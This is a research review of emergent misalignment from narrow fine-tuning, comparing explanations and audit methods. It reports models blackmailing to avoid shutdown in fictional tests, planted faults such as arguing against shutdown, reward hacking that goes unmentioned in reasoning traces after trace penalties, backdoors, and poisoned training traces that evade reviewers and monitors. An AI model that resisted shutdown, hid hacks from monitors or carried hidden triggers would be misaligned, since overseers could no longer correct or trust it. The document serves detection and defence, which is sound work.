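| Overall | 0.233 | −0.023 | 0.257 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) All but one of the controls hardly moved (0.090 at most), so the spread comes from the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning in general or the test questions. The exception was Ministral-3-14B, which shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code. This was the only control that didn't reuse the bad dataset's prompts, so training on code in general may explain part of that model's result.

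Deception stands out, but about a fifth of its gap comes from the controls becoming more honest. Chua and colleagues' control also lied less under pressure than the original model. The grading of deception was weak too. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two judge models' agreement with a human was only 0.44 and 0.36, compared with an average of about 0.6, and each figure rests on roughly 22 responses. Random errors would shrink the difference between the models rather than create it, so the rise in deception is probably real, but I would not rely on its exact size.

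The models differed even more than the behaviours did.

| Model | Overall shift | Deception | Capability (points) | Coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
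| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Ministral's score probably partly reflects lost capability. Across all the combinations, though, capability loss correlated only weakly with the four behaviours most easily confused with it, such as false statements. The drop in coherence is a more serious concern because the benchmark scores only coherent answers, so it excludes many more of Qwen3-8B's answers after training than before.

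Qwen3.8-27B appears immune to this spread, possibly only because the training had little effect on it. Two of the datasets taught behaviours that the benchmark also measures, and the model picked up neither on subjects outside the training data. Domingues and colleagues suspect that their adapters could change too little of its unusual architecture. Gemma-4-31B barely picked up the two behaviours either. A low score therefore isn't good evidence that a model resists the spread of something it has learned.

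The older single rate correlates with the overall amount of change (0.84), but it is a poor guide to which behaviours changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on those questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18, so an auditor who relied on the questions would have passed the dataset.

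The researchers trained each combination only once, so the results don't show how much chance contributed. They also used only one fairly light training recipe, which may be why training on insecure code had a much smaller effect here than in GPT-4o.

### What the referees objected to

The *Peer Review File* records a long argument over whether the original finding was new. The first referee asked how it differed from data poisoning, since a few bad examples were already known to compromise a model's safety. Betley's team replied that earlier attacks made models comply with harmful requests, and that this compliance carried over to similar requests. By contrast, their own model gave harmful answers to harmless questions on unrelated topics.

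The second referee found it unsurprising that narrow training could remove refusals everywhere, since earlier work had found a single direction inside models that controls refusal. The researchers replied that this confuses misuse with misalignment. Their argument is stronger, because their insecure-code model behaved differently from the one trained to comply, and OpenAI's team found the effect in a model without safety training.

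Both referees also raised goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but leads to the wrong behaviour elsewhere. The second referee thought the model had simply inferred a hidden objective from the insecure code and applied it to other questions. The researchers answered that the misbehaviour was too scattered to serve any objective. In one test, it made no important difference whether the model was told in the prompt that it would gain points or lose them.

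This satisfied the first referee but not the second, and the disagreement is partly about terminology. The researchers prefer the term "toxic persona", but a model that infers a persona from its training data is doing something close to what the second referee described. The researchers' evidence does count against the idea that the model pursues a particular goal.

The second referee also disliked the word "emergent", which has an established meaning in the study of complex systems. The researchers defended it with a definition common in work on language models, where an ability is emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini fit that definition. The wider evidence is mixed. One follow-up found that rates rose with size in two of three model families, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size.

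A more practical objection was that real datasets would contain only a small share of bad examples. The researchers pointed to OpenAI's finding that misalignment appeared only when about 25% of the medical examples, or 75% of the code examples, were bad. Those thresholds now look too high, because Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers with only 5% insecure code, provided the test asked for answers formatted like code.

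### When the change stays close to the training data

Some kinds of training change related behaviour without changing the model's general character. When Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real programming tasks, they found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Betley's team cited this result to referees as a realistic form of emergent misalignment, though elsewhere in the same file they say it wasn't broad. It fits better as an outcome separate from emergent misalignment. Tests of honesty might detect this kind of change, which casual questions about ruling the world would miss.

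Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that even broad misalignment varied across test questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared the original model's internal response to each of 822 test prompts with its average internal response to the training prompts. The further a test prompt was from that average, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset.

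That figure would overstate how well distance predicts a single answer, because it comes from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and from the layer of each model that gave the best result. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something malicious. Distance still mattered in the insecure-code dataset, where the closer prompts were not more open-ended.

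Format also made a large difference. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as either advice or code, and the less effective format produced a misalignment rate that was 52.5% lower on average.

Ordinary harmless data seldom causes any of this. Paul Röttger of the University of Oxford, quoted in Science Media Centre's *"Bad behaviour" begets "bad behaviour" in AI*, concluded that emergent misalignment will rarely happen by accident, and the benchmark's controls support that. Röttger also noted that someone who can fine-tune a model can already make it misbehave however they like. That is true of an attacker who controls the training, but less so of one who can only publish a dataset and hope that nobody objects to it. The second attacker would usually want to avoid a broad change of character as much as a loss of refusals.

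It is unknown whether altered reasoning traces cause such a change. The 13 datasets in the benchmark have bad answers, and *Thought Crime* used no traces in training. Chaudhari and colleagues asked their poisoned chemistry models about other subjects, but they looked only for the planted behaviour, so they would have missed a model that had become slightly more deceptive. Running the benchmark on those models, and on copies trained with the original traces, would answer the question.

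## Why does narrow training sometimes spread and sometimes stay contained?

A training set never fully determines what a model learns. If every example is bad medical advice, a model can fit the data by giving bad advice about medicine or by giving bad advice about everything. Both happen. Models trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, while the poisoned chemistry models in *Thought-Transfer* never recommended their invented textbook in answers about other topics.

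Researchers have offered three main explanations: that the general rule is easier to learn, that the behaviour depends on features shared by many prompts, and that training strengthens a character the model has already learned. More than one could be true. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts did badly at predicting the original discovery before it became public.

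### The general rule may be easier to learn

Soligo and colleagues found one direction in a model's internal state that corresponds to general misalignment and another that corresponds to misbehaving only on the training task. They compared the two in three ways:

- *Training loss.* The general direction gave a lower loss, which means that it made the recorded bad answers more probable.
- *Robustness.* Small disturbances did less damage to the general solution. Training moves the weights in noisy steps, so a solution that tolerates small errors should be easier to reach and keep.
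- *Influence on pre-training text.* The general direction had more effect on the kind of text the model originally learned from. This suggests that the model already relied on it, so fine-tuning had less to build.

To get the narrow solution, they added a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If the original model gives the possible next tokens probabilities *p*ᵢ and the fine-tuned model gives them *q*ᵢ, one common form is

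KL = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

Suppose the original model starts a safe answer with probability 0.99 and a harmful one with probability 0.01. If fine-tuning changes these to 0.80 and 0.20, the divergence is 0.18. If nothing changes, it is 0. A penalty on this divergence, applied to prompts on other subjects, discourages changes there but still lets the model give bad medical advice. The model could therefore learn the narrow rule, but ordinary training did not push it to do so.

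Zhang and colleagues tried to keep the effects of narrow training contained without changing the training objective. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the size of the updates changed over time, using smooth decreases, restarts and repeated cycles. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the run that learned the training data better was also better aligned. The largest alignment gap in such a pair was about 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions but only 1 to 4 points on 200 or more, so most of the apparent gap was noise. None of the schedules kept the misalignment contained, though the study covered only one model and one dataset.

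### Why containment might cost extra

A small linear example shows how a general rule can need smaller weights than a narrow one. Suppose the internal representation of every prompt has a part shared by all prompts and a part for its subject, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. Training finds the smallest weights that give an effect of 1 on medical prompts.

The smallest solution has a weight of ½ on the common part and ½ on medicine, giving a squared length of ½. A prompt on another subject also contains the common part, so the effect there is ½. Putting all the weight on medicine would confine the behaviour to medical prompts, but the squared length would be 1, twice as large.

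If the training data also includes examples on *k* other subjects, all with normal answers, the effect on those subjects has to be 0. The weight on the common part then falls to 1 / (*k* + 2), which is also the effect on any subject the data doesn't cover.

| Other subjects with normal answers | Effect on medicine | Effect on an uncovered subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
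| 8 | 1 | 0.10 |

Language models aren't linear, so these numbers only illustrate the idea. The same logic applies to Clarke and colleagues' regression, where clean examples moved the credit for a trait from the task to the trigger.

A result from Google DeepMind also suggests that counterexamples matter. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted traits that a version of Gemini had picked up from the model that wrote its training answers, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples left these traits in place, but replacing the answers with another model's removed them. This may be because replacement adds evidence against a trait as well as removing some of the evidence for it. Engels and Nanda list several other possible explanations, including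 subliminal learning, and still don't know which features of the data carry the traits.

### Features that many prompts share

The common part in the linear example could be as superficial as the tokens that occur in every prompt, such as those the chat template adds around a user's message. The piggyback hypothesis, proposed in June 2026, is that a behaviour can become attached to these tokens during fine-tuning and then appear in any conversation. If this is right, training that discourages such attachments should keep the behaviour closer to the subject of the fine-tuning data.

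The evidence about a prompt's overall format is more direct. Li and colleagues, who found that misalignment weakens with distance from the training prompts, also extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned models. They compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Base model | Training sets compared | Similarity |
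|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd tastes, both as conversation | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice as conversation and as code | 0.46 |

The "odd tastes" dataset contains harmless preferences, such as a fondness for badly played recorder music. It shares only a conversational format with the medical advice, yet training on these two datasets produced more similar directions than training on the same medical advice in two different formats.

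These results conflict with Soligo and colleagues' claim that models fine-tuned on different datasets converge on one representation of misalignment. In another test, Li and colleagues used an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model instead raised it to 15.3%. The convergence may hold only among datasets that look like requests for advice. The argument about ease of learning could still be correct, since it requires only that the general solution be easier to learn for each dataset, and the easiest solution could differ between datasets.

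Zhang and colleagues studied why a model's internal representations of prompts on different subjects shift together during fine-tuning. They measured how much of each test prompt's representation lay in the space that the training prompts mainly occupied before fine-tuning. Test prompts with more overlap later shifted more like the training prompts. At a middle layer, a curve based on the overlap explained 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3% for a similar curve based on random directions. At the last layer, the overlap curve explained only 26%. The comparison covers two closely related Qwen models and measures shifts in internal representations, which do not necessarily lead to bad answers.

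### Characters the model already knows

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose that models learn many characters, or personas, from their original training text. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice about cars strengthens a character who would give that advice, such as a fictional villain, because this lowers the loss. The model then also picks up the character's other habits, which might include expressing a wish to rule the world, even though that has little to do with cars.

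To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state down into a few active "features" out of a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the internal state, and examples of text that activate it strongly give an idea of its meaning. Wang and colleagues' autoencoder for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 that became most active after fine-tuning on bad advice and tested each by steering:

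*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

Here *h* is the internal state, *d* is the feature's direction, and *α* sets the strength of the change and whether it adds or removes the feature.

The most influential feature was a "toxic persona" feature, which responded to quotations from morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The amount by which its activity increased also distinguished every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. Several other influential features concerned sarcasm, so the misalignment involved more than one kind of character. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm and satire, while training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement.

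After reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, o3-mini's reasoning traces mentioned alternative characters more often, including a "bad boy" persona. This fits the persona explanation well, though a persona can appear in a trace without having caused the answer.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security advice produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. Steering a single feature in the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, produced a rate of 62%. As a control, they steered features chosen at random from those that had shifted most in the other three models.

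| Model | Average best rate, chosen features | Average best rate, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The averages for the chosen features are low because only 20% of those tested across the four models caused misalignment at all. The control shows that whether steering makes a model malicious depends on the feature. But how much a feature had shifted during fine-tuning didn't predict how strongly it could steer the model, which doesn't fit well with the idea that training works by strengthening the most influential features. The features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also didn't consistently remove it from the fine-tuned versions, so a feature that can cause a behaviour isn't necessarily the one that training used.

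Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for text that activated the influential features, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but training on machine-written questions and answers based on the same content did. This suggests that training on text about villains isn't enough by itself to bring out the character.

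The question-and-answer structure may matter more than who wrote the text. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. The effect of the upvoted answers is surprising, and the persona explanation doesn't obviously account for it.

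### Is it really a character?

Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. They compared fine-tuned models with original models that they had either told to act evil or shown eight examples of malicious answers. The fine-tuned models tended to be less malicious on prompts further from the training data. Averaged across four models, the correlation between malice and distance was −0.75 after fine-tuning, −0.08 for the models told to be evil, and +0.43 for those shown examples.

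This is good evidence that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch on an evil character for every conversation. It is weaker evidence against Wang and colleagues' version, in which fine-tuning could strengthen a character more on some prompts than on others. Olmo was also an exception to the average, with about the same correlation whether the researchers fine-tuned it (−0.65) or just told it to be evil (−0.66).

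Misalignment that has spread from narrow training can also be easy to remove. Wang and colleagues further trained a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code, and 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. After longer training, the model given health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one given secure code. The broad misalignment and the habit of writing insecure code therefore seem to be at least partly separate, as one would expect from the persona explanation.

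However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that apparently instant recovery in its own experiments was largely due to differences in response length between the datasets. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. It also found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. Nobody has shown that response length explains OpenAI's result, but quick recovery alone is weak evidence of what changed inside the model.

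### What predicts the spread?

Developers can calculate distance from the training prompts before any fine-tuning, which they can't do with the other predictors. It is much worse at predicting the effect of small changes in wording. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of the same eight questions. Depending on the tokens, the average malice score for a question varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, and distance was almost useless for predicting which versions would score highly.

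A direction fitted to the models' malice scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. But fitting it requires answers from the fine-tuned model, so developers can't use it to predict the problem before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used the original model's internal response to each question to predict how harmful the fine-tuned model's answer would be. Their predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, but the predictor also had to be fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions.

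Training loss also helps predict whether narrow training will spread. In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models became more misaligned as they fitted the bad examples better. This seems to conflict with *SilentCall* and the work on inductive backdoors, where runs with nearly identical loss behaved very differently, perhaps because loss tracks a gradual change of character better than it tracks a backdoor, which either forms or doesn't.

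Internal features can also give a warning before the behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test. The feature was also more active in a model that scored 0% after learning to cheat on programming tasks.

### Good behaviour doesn't always spread either

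If these explanations describe training in general, they should also apply when developers teach a model to behave well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one in which an AI agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate on three such tests after different kinds of training.

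| Additional training | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also discusses its values | 3% |
| The same, with about three times as much data | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite | 19% |

The advice dataset was the least like the tests, since the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it. Training on it still matched the best result with 28 times less data. It also gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the tests didn't reduce misalignment on held-out audit measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations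 unlike its training.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right can work better than demonstrating it, and the last row of the table supports this. In the final rewrite, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, training on the advice had almost no effect, so the unfamiliar setting can't have been what made the dataset work. The explanations were addressed to the user, because the training data contained no hidden reasoning traces.

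Plain demonstrations may also have had little effect because a model that already behaves well can easily predict them, whereas it predicts bad advice less well and so changes more when trained on it. Nobody has tested whether this explains the difference.

Other results from the same work bear on the explanations above:

- Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. The model also behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Both findings fit the idea that training shapes a character.
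- Adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety conversations improved results on the dilemmas faster, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations. The dilemmas involve tools, so this fits the idea that shared features of the prompt carry behaviour from one setting to another.

Training aimed at one fault can carry over to other tests of that fault. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that developed training methods against ten known faults, such as deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on larger models. But carrying over from one measure of a known fault to another is a much shorter step than spreading between unrelated subjects, such as from car repair to bank robbery.

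Anthropic's experience since then has been mixed. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a researcher's overall judgement, given without a rate, but it comes from the company that reported the successes in May.

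### What would a reasoning fault do?

Nobody has tested these explanations on a model with deliberately distorted reasoning. The table lists what each explanation seems to imply for three faults from earlier sections, and all the entries are inferences.

| Fault | If general rules are easier to learn | If shared features carry it | If training strengthens a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| False rule about aromaticity | Stays in chemistry, as no simpler general rule would produce it | Fades as questions become less like the altered examples | Stays in chemistry, as an honest assistant can be mistaken |
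| Recommending one VPN company | May widen into recommending products in general | Appears where a question resembles the altered passages | Spreads if the traces read like a salesperson's |
| Careless reasoning in every trace | Spreads, as "trust the first guess" is simpler than a rule for one subject | Spreads wherever the model writes similar traces | Spreads to other kinds of carelessness |

The existing results roughly fit this, since Yan and colleagues' careless traces affected refusals and the faults planted in chemistry didn't show up elsewhere. But the chemistry models also learned from 990 clean traces, many of them on other subjects, while Yan and colleagues' models had no such counterexamples. Those clean traces could have kept the fault from spreading, whatever kind of fault it was.

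The VPN experiment is harder to explain by shared prompts, because the recommendation carried over from chemistry questions to privacy questions, which should be far apart. The altered traces did mention privacy, so distance from their text might predict the effect where distance from the chemistry questions fails. Researchers could check this on the existing models without new training.

Persona features could be checked in the same way. If a planted error about aromaticity left the toxic persona and sarcasm features unchanged, the model probably hadn't learned it as part of a malicious character. Those features would then give an auditor no early warning. An attacker also has a reason to include many clean examples on other subjects, since keeping a fault from spreading leaves an auditor fewer places to find it.

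## Which audits and repairs work better?

People who use a model through a website can only ask it questions, but a developer who fine-tuned it can also check where the data came from, read the reasoning traces and measure what changed inside the network. The audits below follow roughly that order. Most of them come from research on triggers and hidden behaviors, and almost nobody has tried them on deliberately distorted reasoning.

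### Where the data and weights came from

Minnich and colleagues describe how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's programs. An attacker could also tamper with the system where another model writes the training traces. A developer therefore needs a record of where the data, the traces and the starting weights came from.

Such a record can sometimes expose altered traces that data filters missed. Suppose someone republishes s1K with 10 altered traces. Comparing the copy with the original file line by line would find all 10 in seconds and flag no clean ones. In *Thought-Transfer*, an AI reviewer missed most of the best-hidden traces.

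Comparing a dataset with its original only works if a clean original exists. If the attacker was the original publisher, there isn't one. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, has the same limit. It can show that a download matches the file the publisher released, but not that the publisher was honest.

A developer who keeps the original weights, the exact version of the data and the training settings can later retrain without a suspect source, either to repair the model or to make a matched control.

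### A small training step that draws out hidden behaviour

Questions about the right subject can reveal a fault quickly, but an auditor may not know which conditions trigger it. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tried to get around this by training the suspect model a little further.

The auditor fine-tunes the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour under some unknown condition should need only a small change to show it everywhere. A model without it has more to learn. After 100 training steps, another language model scores the answers to new prompts, and the auditor calculates

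recovered share = score after limited training / score after full training

If limited training gives a score of 48 and full training gives 75, the recovered share is 0.64. The auditor then repeats the measurement on a model believed not to have the behaviour, or with examples of other behaviours.

For the main test, Kane and colleagues gave each of five 8-billion-parameter models one hidden fault:

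- endorsing a user's fallacious argument
- ignoring an obvious risk
- leaving a task unfinished
- arguing against its own shutdown
- recommending a tempting short-term choice over a better long-term one

The faults appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. In one training example for the first fault, a user with two friends who broke their leases cheaply concludes that a month's rent is the standard penalty. The faulty answer agrees, while the good answer points out that two cases don't establish a standard.

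In ten conventional tests with 100 answers each, these models and their controls revealed the faults at indistinguishable rates. Five tests supplied the start of an answer for the model to continue, and five cast the model as a character other than an AI assistant. Limited training did distinguish the models from their controls.

| Models and behaviours | Compared with | Share of weights trained | Result |
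|---|---|---|---|
| Five models with planted faults | Matched controls | Mostly 3–10% | All five separated |
| The same five models | The other four faults | 5% | Four showed their own fault almost fully |
| Seven models from AuditBench, a public test suite | The original Qwen3-14B | 10–20% | All seven separated |
| Gemma 3 27B, apparent emotional distress | Two other models | 15–25% | Separated |
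| Qwen3.6-35B, false claims to have run code | Two behaviours not found in it | 5% | Recovered share of 0.64, compared with 0.00 |

The exception in the second row was the unfinished-task fault, which all five models struggled to learn. In the AuditBench test, the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviour. For a model that invented citations, for instance, the examples attributed work to the wrong authors. So an auditor may not need to guess the fault exactly, though it is unclear how close the guess has to be.

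Kane and colleagues didn't establish how often the method misses a fault or raises a false alarm. The method separated all 12 models in the first and third rows, but 12 successes in 12 independent trials would still be compatible with a miss rate of about 22%. The researchers also chose AuditBench models whose behaviour differed clearly from the original's before the extra training, so these may have been easy cases.

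The controls in the first row also have a weakness, because their training included good answers under the same "nobody will review this" prompts, which may have made it harder to teach them the faults. The AuditBench comparison avoids this problem by using the original model instead.

It is also hard to choose how many weights to train. If an auditor trains too few, no model learns anything, and if they train too many, every model learns the behaviour. Gemma needed 15% to 25% in one experiment, but 5% was enough in another. An auditor would have to try several percentages and decide in advance what counts as a difference.

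The fallacy test comes closest to testing for distorted reasoning, but it measures whether a model accepts a user's bad argument, not whether it produces its own. Limited training might add little for the false rule about aromaticity, because an auditor who suspected that rule enough to write examples of it could ask about aromaticity directly and see the error in 43% of answers. It is more useful when the fault also depends on a condition the auditor can't guess.

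### What a reasoning trace can show

Reading a model's reasoning traces works best when the fault is explicit in them. In *Thought Crime*, a monitor flagged most explicit plans to resist shutdown but missed most of the false claims about sleeping pills that sounded innocent.

Training can also make traces less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, to the model's written reasoning. Wording related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

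Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives another important figure, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the same run. If the number of hacks rose by that much, the percentages work out roughly like this:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
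| Mentioned in the trace | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Counting only the hacks that the model mentioned would have shown a fall of about 10%, although hacking had increased. The number of unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled.

This was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The figures show that a cleaner trace isn't good evidence of better behaviour, especially if somebody trained the trace to look clean. Because Google used reinforcement learning, they don't show how supervised fine-tuning on altered traces would affect a monitor.

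Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their traces. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any later model, but that the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist when Google released the model. An auditor who relies on traces should first measure how well the model can control them.

### When there is no trace to read

Some experimental models reason without words. At each step, the model's internal state becomes its next input, and only the final answer is turned into text. Ramjee (*Ulterior Motives*, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a very small model with 124 million parameters, to reason this way using 12,000 everyday moral situations.

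Ramjee used two triggers. The first was meant to make the model reason immorally but still give a moral answer, and the second was meant to let the immoral reasoning influence the answer.

| First trigger | Second trigger | Reasoning taught in training | Moral answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Moral | 94.2% |
| Yes | No | Immoral | 91.7% |
| No | Yes | Moral | 93.8% |
| Yes | Yes | Immoral | 12.4% |

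Testing only the answers would hardly distinguish the first three rows, so Ramjee trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal state. Ramjee trained them to distinguish the fourth row from the third, where the answers differ, then tested them on distinguishing the second row from the first, where the answers are nearly the same. Accuracy on this test fell from 89.4% at the first reasoning step to 58.3% at the sixth, and guessing would give 50%.

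Ramjee concludes that the model plans something immoral early on and then suppresses it. But in both comparisons, the first trigger is present on only one side, so a probe could succeed just by detecting that trigger. The trigger's influence on the internal state might then fade over the six steps, which would explain the falling accuracy equally well. The probes did detect a state in which the second trigger would lead to immoral answers, which is useful. Showing that they detected immoral reasoning would require a matched control with the same trigger but moral reasoning throughout.

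Probes of this kind also need labelled examples of the fault. Ramjee had thousands because the experiment created it.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A developer who has the original model can look for changes without knowing what the fault is. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after narrow fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

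δ = average internal state after − average internal state before

Although the texts had nothing to do with the training data, δ still reflected it. A model trained on false facts about baking leaned slightly towards the topic of baking, whatever text it was given. The researchers translated δ into related words. They also added it to the model's internal state while the model generated text, and the result often resembled the fine-tuning data.

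An AI agent received this information and had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Twenty had learned false facts, six were broadly misaligned, six played a word-guessing game, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

| Information given to the agent | Prompts it could send | Found the broad aim | Found most details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
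| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This result is encouraging because false facts are fairly close to a planted reasoning error. But Minder and colleagues found that the traces were so clear because the models had trained on data with a single theme. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad aim of the fine-tuning.

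The poisoned datasets in *Thought-Transfer* had 99 clean traces for every altered one. For a model trained on one of these datasets, the comparison would probably reveal training on long solutions to science and mathematics problems, which the developer already knows about.

### Weights, activations and controls

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026), Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin compared methods that look for changes in a model's weights, activations or output probabilities. They planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and had each method rank the words most associated with the change. If a model has learned to bring up whales, for example, a good method should rank "whale" near the top.

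They also trained a second version of each backdoor to leave less trace on ordinary text. The table gives the best rank that any target word reached, out of 72,558, with the strongest weight method and with the basic activation method.

| What the model does | Weights | Weights, less trace | Activations | Activations, less trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a hostile phrase after a trigger | 2 | 3 | 267 | 8,387 |
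| Mentions whales after a trigger | 1 | 1 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a trigger | 7 | 4 | 1,540 | 1,353 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 3 | 61 | 2,012 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 1 | 2,209 | 2,864 |

The last two rows are the most relevant because the subject itself acts as the trigger. The weight method did well on both. A better way of translating activations into words raised "whale" from 131st to 2nd in the second row, but didn't restore the result after training had reduced the trace. Comparing output probabilities worked very well on three of the original backdoors but failed on their second versions.

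The weight method missed the whale backdoor in other variants, but activation and output comparisons detected it. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore recommend using both kinds of method.

In an adapter version of the harmful-requests backdoor, the best weight method ranked a refusal word first, but refusal words ranked just as high in a matched control that had learned to refuse every harmful request. The ranking therefore showed that training had affected refusals, but not that the model had a backdoor. A search for the triggers themselves also ranked some triggers first in both the backdoored models and their controls.

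These tests were easier than a realistic audit. Between 20% and 50% of the training examples contained the planted behaviour, and the researchers needed to know the target words to score the lists. An auditor would have to notice the important word without knowing it in advance. The name of a VPN company might stand out, but a false rule about aromaticity would probably produce words such as "benzene" and "ring", which accurate chemistry lessons would also produce.

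Microsoft has developed a scanner for backdoors with unknown triggers. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, it relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their training data and on unusual attention patterns. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested only a version of the memorisation step, not the whole scanner, and it never ranked a trigger above 2,950th. Distorted reasoning may be harder to detect, since it needn't have a memorable trigger phrase.

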